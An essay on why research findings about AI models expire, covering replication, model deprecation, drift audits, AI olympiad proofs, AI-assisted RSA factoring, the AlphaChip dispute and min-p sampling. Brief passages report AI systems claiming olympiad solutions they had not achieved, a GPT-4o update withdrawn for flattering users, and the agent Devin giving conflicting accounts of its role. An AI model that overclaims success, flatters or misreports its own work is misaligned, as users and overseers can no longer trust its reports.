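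Queen and Zou write that most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the expired effects lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic a month and a half after researchers described the problem, but a stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The 16-month average leaves out the 28 findings that haven't expired, so it understates how long a typical finding lasts. According to the same article, about 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication, which means the median finding lasts more than two years.

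Mistakes on questions with a clear right answer seem to fade fastest, presumably because developers can check the answers automatically and train on them. Models' preferences are harder to correct, and training can strengthen them. According to TechInsider, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings. Some weaknesses may also come from how models store what they learn. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't say what B is. This finding still holds, but less strongly than it once did.

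The evidence for differences between topics is weaker. Three of the ten findings about models as judges persist or have strengthened, compared with eight of the other 40, but chance could easily produce that difference. Six of the eleven findings on flattery and deception have expired, but one of the three findings that have strengthened is also about flattery.

The method has other weak points. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and papers often attract citations because their results are striking. Some of those results will have been too high by chance, so a new test would find a smaller effect even if the models hadn't changed. If the true effect was half as large as reported, its relative size would be 0.5 from the start. The panel also includes no models from before July 2024, although the findings date back to late 2022. The trend line for an early finding therefore has no model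 from its own time, which makes it harder to tell whether the models improved or the original effect was exaggerated.

Contamination could also make a finding seem outdated. A model may give the right number of r's in "strawberry" because the question has appeared on thousands of web pages, but still miscount the letters in a rarer word.

These weaknesses make the exact counts uncertain. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the true share of expired findings could be between about 30% and 58%. But some of the improvements are so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain most of the change.

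### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

Some conclusions about AI stop being true within months. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Earlier tests had mostly checked only final answers, but these problems require full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two judges with olympiad experience graded each solution out of seven points. None of the six models in the first round of grading averaged more than 2.0 points out of 42, though the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

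Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were far from capable of rigorous reasoning at this level, and suggested that training methods such as GRPO might not be enough. They later added newer models, and DeepSeek-R1 shows how quickly the results changed. The original version scored 2.0 points, and the version of May 28, 2025 scored 12.6. The newer version came out after the olympiad, so its training data might have included solutions, and the judges weren't fully blind to which model they were grading.

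Neither objection applies to new competitions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USA olympiad, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6, in a test by MathArena, an evaluation platform at ETH Zurich.

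The 2026 percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, because three AI models graded the 2026 proofs. Petrov and colleagues had tried AI graders in 2025 and found that they inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. Later models are presumably better graders, and using three reduces the influence of any one model's bias. Human referees have since accepted AI proofs of research problems in First Proof, which shows that models can now write rigorous proofs.

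The original version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about 2 points in *Proof or Bluff?*, and that will remain true of that version. The paper's conclusion about "current" models is out of date because the word refers to different models every few months, not because the result failed to replicate.

### Citing old failures as present limits

Someone who quotes the olympiad scores of early 2025 as evidence of what AI can't do now is underclaiming. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the language-model researcher Samuel Bowman warned that researchers who want to counter hype may cite failures of old or weak models as if they were limits of the whole technology. He argued that critics who do this lose credibility once readers see the systems succeed, and that it leaves people unprepared for the harm that more capable systems could do. Overclaiming is the same kind of error, since it also applies a result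 to systems that nobody tested.

An April 2026 article in PLOS One reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Stephen Turner, who gives this example in a comment on Queen and Zou, considers the study sound, and the article acknowledges the limitation in its discussion section. But a reader who sees only the general claim will think it describes the AI of 2026.

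Language models are usually more than a year old by the time studies using them appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons involving language models. The median model was 474 days old, or almost 16 months, when the study using it appeared online. In 2026, 68.7% of the studies used models at least a year old.

Turner advises researchers to publish preprints before peer review, or perhaps skip the review if the results would be outdated by the time it ends. Preprints do help, since in 2024 the median model was 226 days old in preprints and 504 days old in journal articles. Skipping the review is riskier, because reviewers may catch a faulty baseline or an unfair grader, which testing a newer model wouldn't fix. Researchers can instead publish the preprint immediately and add results for newer models during the review. Even that may be too slow for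 some claims. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that a new system may overturn a result the week after its publication.

We can still learn something about new models from old ones. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, is interested in cases where several obsolete models fail in the same way, because this may point to a fundamental limitation of the technology. A shared failure is a good reason to run the test on newer models, but it isn't strong evidence of a limitation. In the first round of *Proof or Bluff?*, models from several companies all failed and wrongly claimed success, yet their successors wrote good proofs within months. Models of the same period share many training methods, so they can share a weakness that the next method removes.

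### When the original model is gone

Repeating a test on the original model is often impossible. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that use closed models from major companies. By June 2026, 71.6% of them relied on at least one model that its developer had deprecated (marked for retirement), and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been shut down. The number of papers citing deprecated models had nearly tripled since late 2025.

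A model can also change while its name stays the same. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head* reported that GPT-4's success rate at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so a score of 2.4% points more to a new tendency to answer "no" than to a loss of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) likewise found no sign of lost ability.

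Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, followed this problem over 13 months by repeating a fairness audit. Models from five companies received a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison the pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, gender and university varied. Each run covered 216 combinations 25 times, or 5,400 requests, and the whole study made 248,400. The first audit, in September 2025, used four models. This is what had happened to them by the autumn of 2026:

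| Model | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on June 1, 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on May 31, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini had used |
| GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same name, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on January 14, 2027 |

Facchini could therefore repeat the audit only on GPT-4.1. In September 2025, the model had given founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua about €17,000 more than founders from less prestigious universities. A year later, the gap was about €13,000. It had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts, and this drop of 0.10 was the smallest change in the gap that the audit could reliably detect. For the effects of a founder's origin, the smallest reliably detectable change was 0.16 to 0.17, and the bonus for French names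 fell by more than that, from 0.30 to zero.

Those limits treat every request as independent. But the audit used only 36 names, so a stricter analysis treats each name as one unit. In that analysis, none of the nine effects changed significantly on its own after correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all nine gave a p-value of 0.005, so the overall pattern probably did change, but it is unclear which effects did.

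Another weakness is that Facchini ran each model only once per date and so couldn't measure how much its results normally vary between runs. Claude Fable 5.1's bonus for famous universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a larger change than GPT-4.1's in a year, and Facchini can't tell whether this was noise. GPT-4.1's bonus rose only from 0.37 in September 2026 to 0.38 in October.

The cause of GPT-4.1's change is also unknown. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect the output of an unchanged model. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it has disclosed this only in its changelog. An employer in New York City can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found no notice period that long, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months'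 notice despite promising six in their policies.

### Has the model got worse since last month?

Users often suspect that a company has quietly weakened a model after its launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, a project that tests this suspicion on Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first gave the model 2,336 questions four times each. About 97% of them were useless for detecting small changes because the model got them right every time or wrong every time. LiveNerf therefore uses the same prompts and settings every day to ask 78 questions that the model sometimes gets right.

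The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Neither change was statistically significant. The smallest change LiveNerf could reliably detect between two ten-day periods was about 6.6 points, or five of its 78 questions. If results on all the other questions stayed the same, that change would move the score on the original 2,336 questions by only 0.2 points, which is too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

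NinjaHawk also made known changes on purpose to see whether LiveNerf would notice them:

| Change | Accuracy (points) | Length of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium reasoning effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low reasoning effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | −23% |

These trials used fewer answers than a ten-day period of the daily tests, and accuracy alone couldn't reliably show that an older model had replaced the new one. Output length was a clearer sign of reduced effort, and it hardly changed in the daily tests, so Anthropic probably didn't cut the model's reasoning effort sharply during that month. LiveNerf can't rule out a smaller loss of accuracy or a change that affects only long conversations or coding agents. It also began two and a half days after the launch, so it would have missed any earlier change.

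### How to make findings last longer

The easiest remedy is to date the claim and name the exact version of the model. A later model could falsify "language models can't write proofs", but not "DeepSeek-R1's original version scored 2 of 42 points in spring 2025". Yet *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* found an exact version in only 14% of mentions of closed models. Readers may still generalise from a dated claim, but they can see how old the evidence is.

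Saved prompts and outputs remain useful after a company retires the model. Other researchers can regrade the answers or look for faults in the questions, though they can't try a better prompt. Facchini had kept the original prompts and could show that they were identical in both years, so different prompts couldn't explain GPT-4.1's change. But the 2025 records don't include the model name the server reported, so Facchini can't prove which model answered.

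Anyone with enough hardware can keep running a model with downloadable weights after a service retires it. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, is gone from the service Facchini used, but its weights are public. However, the best open models trail the best closed ones, and researchers mostly use small open models, with an average of about 25 billion parameters per paper. A finding about such a model is easy to reproduce but may not apply to the systems that most people use. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often don't question their choice of model. A sensible compromise is to test both an open model, so that others can reproduce the result later, and a leading closed model, to check whether the result holds for widely used systems.

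Only a new test can show whether a finding still holds. Automatic tests such as LiveNerf are easy to repeat, and Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever a company announces a model retirement or redirect, instead of once a year. Experiments with human participants are much harder to repeat. Reiter's example is a randomised trial in which people used language models to answer health questions. Researchers can't recruit new participants for such a trial every time a model is released.

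Researchers can also make claims about many models instead of one. In Facchini's study, all 16 runs showed a preference for founders from famous universities, across five companies and 13 months, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. The general claim that these models favour such founders has held for longer than any single measurement of the effect. Claims about trends can fail too, especially when they rest on a few models from the same period. All six models in the first round of *Proof or Bluff?* scored between 0.9 and 2.0 points, and a trend line through those scores would not have predicted a gold medal four months later.

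## Must a result be replicable or new to have engineering value?

An engineer who needs a method for next month's product mostly wants to know whether it will work in that product. The method may be decades old, and the experiment that made it famous may never have been repeated. A result can also be new and proved but have no practical use yet. Two groups of results from autumn 2026 show the difference.

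### An old method sets new records

RSA encryption relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the encryption. To find out how large the number has to be, people try to factor published challenge numbers. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring an 829-bit number took about 2,700 core-years with CADO-NFS, an open-source program. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the 829-bit record was broken twice in September 2026, first by Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition, who factored an 862-bit number, and then by Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who factored an 896-bit one.

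Readers can check the result without repeating the computation. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit primes, and a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second. Readers can also check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

Multiplying the factors confirms that they are correct, but it doesn't show who or what found them. An early report in Scientific American said that Lu had seemingly not used AI, although Cognition's agent Devin had given conflicting accounts. Ivezic credits Devin with a part in the work.

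These records involved little new mathematics. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), adds that the run used up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs and that the underlying method didn't become meaningfully faster.

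The practical consequences are larger. For a number N, the method takes time roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. Factoring it would take about 900 GPU-years, or just over five months on 2,048 GPUs. The estimate is rough because the formula ignores memory and communication between machines, but it fits Weis's conclusion that 1024-bit keys are vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets. A 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the record, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same estimate.

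In November, Google DeepMind's agents did find new methods. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the agents worked with cryptographers to reduce the cost of forging signatures and factoring keys. Cryptographers learn more from these methods than from the September records, but the owner of a 1024-bit key should replace it either way.

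### A new theorem with no use yet

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and medical scanners and mobile phones compute it constantly. Since 1965, the standard algorithm has needed on the order of n log n operations for n samples. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that needs on the order of n(log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³.

For a million samples, log n is about 20, and 20 to the power 10⁻¹³ is about 1.0000000000003. All else being equal, the new algorithm would therefore save about three operations in ten trillion. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now".

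Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved a much stronger result. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum number of operations is about n√(log n), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. An outsider rebuilt and checked the proof's accompanying Lean code within a day. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20, so the saving could be at most a factor of about √20, or 4.5, before constant factors.

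Maier expects very little to change in practice. The theorem counts only arithmetic operations, while real programs spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. The paper also gives no program and no explicit constants, and a large constant could make the new algorithm slower at every size anyone uses.

OpenAI's method for multiplying very large whole numbers improves on the previous best by a factor of (log n)^ε, where ε is just 2⁻¹⁸². In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026), who co-invented the previous best method, considers the result plausible and the improvement enormous, but hadn't checked the details. Harvey explains that mathematicians care about it because, as n grows without limit, even this tiny power of log n eventually exceeds the gains that earlier researchers had made.

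In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's papers, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them would find some. That possibility is a good reason to study the proofs, but not for an engineer to replace a working program.

### Google's chip layouts

Google's method for laying out chips is a harder case because Google uses it but outsiders dispute the main claim about it. A block of a chip contains large memory units, called macros, and many small logic cells. The placement of the macros affects the length of the wires, and therefore the chip's speed and power use.

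In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to place a chip's macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional algorithm then placed the small cells in groups. The network's reward depended on estimates of wire length, wire crowding and cell density. The network trained first on earlier chip blocks (pre-training) and then on the new block. The paper claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures. The tests used blocks of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and also compared the method with an academic layout program.

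Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had released much of the code but not its chip designs, so the team rebuilt the missing parts and used public designs. They compared the method with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but also accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. Google's method usually did no better than simulated annealing, and generally did worse than commercial software and human experts. The team also found that Google's code used cell positions from a commercial design tool, which improved its results.

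Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, went further in *The False Dawn* (2023), arguing that the Nature paper lacked strong baselines and did not disclose enough data, and that its method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells such software. The critique also relied on other people's experiments, mainly those of Cheng and colleagues and an unpublished study by other Google researchers.

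Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method as published:

| | Nature paper | Cheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on earlier blocks | Yes | No |
| Processes collecting training experience | 512 | 26 |
| GPUs for training | 16 | 8 |

They also objected that the training had stopped too early and that the test designs used outdated manufacturing technology. These objections are serious, since a learning method will probably do worse with less training. As with gpt-oss, the low scores may be due to the outsiders' set-up.

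But Cheng and colleagues had a reason to skip pre-training. Google hadn't released a pre-trained network, and its own code page said that, on one public processor design, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's. As for the objection about computing power, simulated annealing can also improve with more computing time, so a fair comparison would give every method equal resources.

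Nature added a warning to the paper in 2023 while it investigated, and removed the warning in September 2024, when the original team published an addendum. Google also released a pre-trained network and named the method AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues then published an updated assessment that included pre-training and a stronger version of simulated annealing, and again found no advantage for Google's method. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, so people on both sides now have commercial interests.

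Google's strongest evidence is that it manufactures the chips. It says it used AlphaChip for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive TPU generations, and that the wires were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in layouts by its human designers. The chip company MediaTek has also adapted the method.

This is good evidence that the method works well enough for demanding commercial use, since Google's engineers would be unlikely to keep using layouts that made their chips fail. But it isn't evidence that the method beats a well-tuned alternative. Suppose the human layout of a block needs 100 metres of wire, AlphaChip's needs 94, and a well-tuned simulated annealing program's would need 92. Google would get working chips with 6% less wire, and nobody would notice that a simpler method could have done better.

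The average improvement could also overstate the method's usual performance if engineers used AlphaChip only on blocks where it had won. Wire length is only a partial measure of a finished chip's quality. An independent team could settle the dispute by running all the methods on the same modern blocks, with the same amount of computing, and comparing the final speed, power use and area. Until someone does, one can consistently believe both that Google was right to use AlphaChip and that the Nature paper didn't establish that it was better than the other methods.

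### Do engineers need to know why a method works?

Machine-learning researchers had argued about this long before the chip dispute. Ali Rahimi said in a talk at the NIPS conference in December 2017 that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made advances in metalwork and glass, but their theories were wrong, and they also believed they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing apps but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

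Rahimi's strongest argument is that nobody can predict when a method will fail unless they know why it works. In one of the talk's examples, a team had a working system but didn't know it depended on how a widely used program rounded numbers. When somebody else changed the rounding, the team's error rate jumped from under 25% to over 99%.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. Researchers had also neglected neural networks for years because the theory was poor, although the networks worked. Engineers would lose many good methods if they had to explain each one before using it.

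However, the history doesn't show that careful experiments are unnecessary. The Wright brothers had no complete theory of flight, but they measured the lift of many wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Rahimi and Recht later said they wanted simple experiments as well as simple theorems. An engineer can therefore use an unexplained method if someone has tested it under the conditions in which it will run.

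Batch normalization, a technique that Rahimi singled out, is useful even though the original explanation of why it works was probably wrong. It rescales the values inside a neural network during training, and its inventors said that this helped by keeping each layer's inputs stable. Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding noise that made the inputs less stable. The networks still trained about as well as they did without the noise.

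Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argue in *Winner's Curse?* that researchers have little incentive to find out why a new method beats earlier ones on a benchmark, since the better score already makes the paper easier to publish. They cite cases in which older methods, once properly tuned, matched newer ones, and they recommend removing parts of a method one at a time and reporting where it fails.

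One objection is that wins are easier to check than explanations. If reviewers rewarded explanations, they might get more stories like the one about batch normalization, which persuaded many people for years. Sculley and colleagues can answer that the experiments they recommend would expose such stories, but this works only if reviewers demand those experiments instead of accepting a plausible account.

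### Is it worth running the same code again?

Chris Drummond argued in *Replicability is not Reproducibility: Nor is it Good Science* (2009) that exact re-running has little scientific value. If a second team uses the same data and code, it mostly learns that the code produces the published numbers. If it changes the data, the software and other details that shouldn't matter, and the result still appears, the claim has passed a real test. Drummond therefore opposed making researchers submit everything needed for an exact rerun, which would cost a lot of work for little benefit. (Drummond calls exact re-running "replicability", the reverse of the usage here.)

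The training bugs that Limozin and colleagues found support this argument, because the original code would have repeated the error every time it ran. But the case also supports an objection, since they could trace the error to particular lines only because the training software was public. Shared code also helps a second team find out whether a different result comes from a mistake or a changed setting, which the chip researchers couldn't easily do.

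Re-running the original code exactly may matter more to engineers than to scientists, who learn little more from the tenth identical run. An engineer who adopts a method often runs the inventors' code, so it is useful to know that the code works on another machine and gives the reported result.

### Why critics struggle to publish

Checking old results brings researchers few rewards, because peer reviewers usually want something new. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that reviewers who don't care about the original paper tend to find a correction of it uninteresting, while reviewers connected to it may oppose the correction. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because the field wouldn't value a paper about it.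 A published critique of a well-known image recognition paper got 2% as many citations as that paper.

Much of this evidence is anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. Critical papers sometimes succeed. A 2021 study that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award, and ICML accepted *Spurious Rewards* in 2026. But errors are likely to get through review, because NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and its unpaid reviewers have only a few weeks.

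Reviewers can also misjudge novelty. Francesco Orabona, a co-author of the proposal, argued that the core idea of a prize-winning 2023 paper on setting learning rates automatically was eight years old. If Orabona is right, the prize committee gave credit to the wrong people, but a programmer who finds the method convenient has no reason to stop using it.

The proposal is a separate, peer-reviewed track at the major conferences for papers that challenge earlier work. Reviewers would judge how rigorous and important a critique is rather than how new its method is. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticised. The track would also cover results that are reproducible but misleading. For example, some experiments showed that AI models degrade badly when they train on earlier models' output, but the experimenters had thrown away all the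 human-written data at each step. When other researchers kept that data, the models degraded little or not at all.

One such critique is *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch. It concerns min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next token that discards every token whose probability is below a certain fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 8% if the top token has a probability of 80%, but 1% if the top token has 10%. The method therefore keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible than when the model is confident. Nguyen and colleagues had claimed that min-p produces both better and more varied text than established methods, and ICLR chose their paper for one of its few oral presentations in 2025.

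The critics disputed all the main evidence for min-p. The original human evaluation left out the scores for one of the three methods, and a proper analysis of the full data showed no advantage for min-p. On benchmarks, min-p did no better than the other methods when each was tried with the same number of settings. The critics also found the reports of tests with AI judges unclear and inconsistent, and they couldn't substantiate the claim that 49,000 GitHub projects used min-p.

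Nguyen and colleagues removed the claim about GitHub and ran a new human evaluation with different software, a different task and different scoring rules. With so many changes, the new study couldn't confirm the original human results. It could have supported the general claim, but the critics read its results as further evidence that min-p isn't better. Min-p looks most useful at high temperatures, where unrestricted sampling tends to produce nonsense, but a fair comparison has to allow lower temperatures for the other methods.

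Popular language-model software offers min-p, as the original team pointed out. As with AlphaChip, this shows that people find the method usable, but it doesn't show that the method is better than the alternatives. Min-p may well be harmless even if it brings no benefit, in which case users would have little reason to remove it.

A refutation can also be wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues give an example. Critics of a method for protecting image classifiers from manipulated pictures announced that it didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A special track might also attract trivial complaints or campaigns against well-known researchers. The proposal's safeguards are strict reviews and a right of reply, but these require more work from already overloaded reviewers.

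No major machine-learning conference had such a track when the proposal appeared in mid-2025. Some existing outlets come close. The journal TMLR invites reproducibility studies and gives them a certificate, and ICLR's blog published the re-analysis of *GSM-Symbolic*. But most get less attention than a conference's main programme, and many focus on whether a result can be repeated rather than whether it supports its conclusion.

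### Deciding whether to adopt a result

How much evidence an engineer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Trying min-p means changing one setting, and anyone who dislikes the output can undo it the same afternoon. A bad chip layout can waste months. A chip company considering AlphaChip should therefore lay out several of its own blocks with both AlphaChip and its present software, give both the same computing time and engineering effort, and compare the finished designs. The company would then know whether AlphaChip works better on those blocks, even if nobody ever replicated the results in Nature.

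The company also needs to know how much the method costs to run and maintain, how it fails, and whether engineers will notice when it does. If the company's future chips will differ from those in the trial, it should test the method on the new kind of block before relying on it. Novelty hardly matters here, except that a new method may be patented and an old one's faults are more likely to be known.

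A scientist also needs to know what caused the improvement. For AlphaChip, that means testing it on designs that other teams can get, with and without pre-training, and against rival methods given the same amount of computing. A claim of novelty also requires a search of earlier work. An explanation of why the method works should yield a prediction that nobody has tested yet, such as which kinds of block won't benefit from pre-training.
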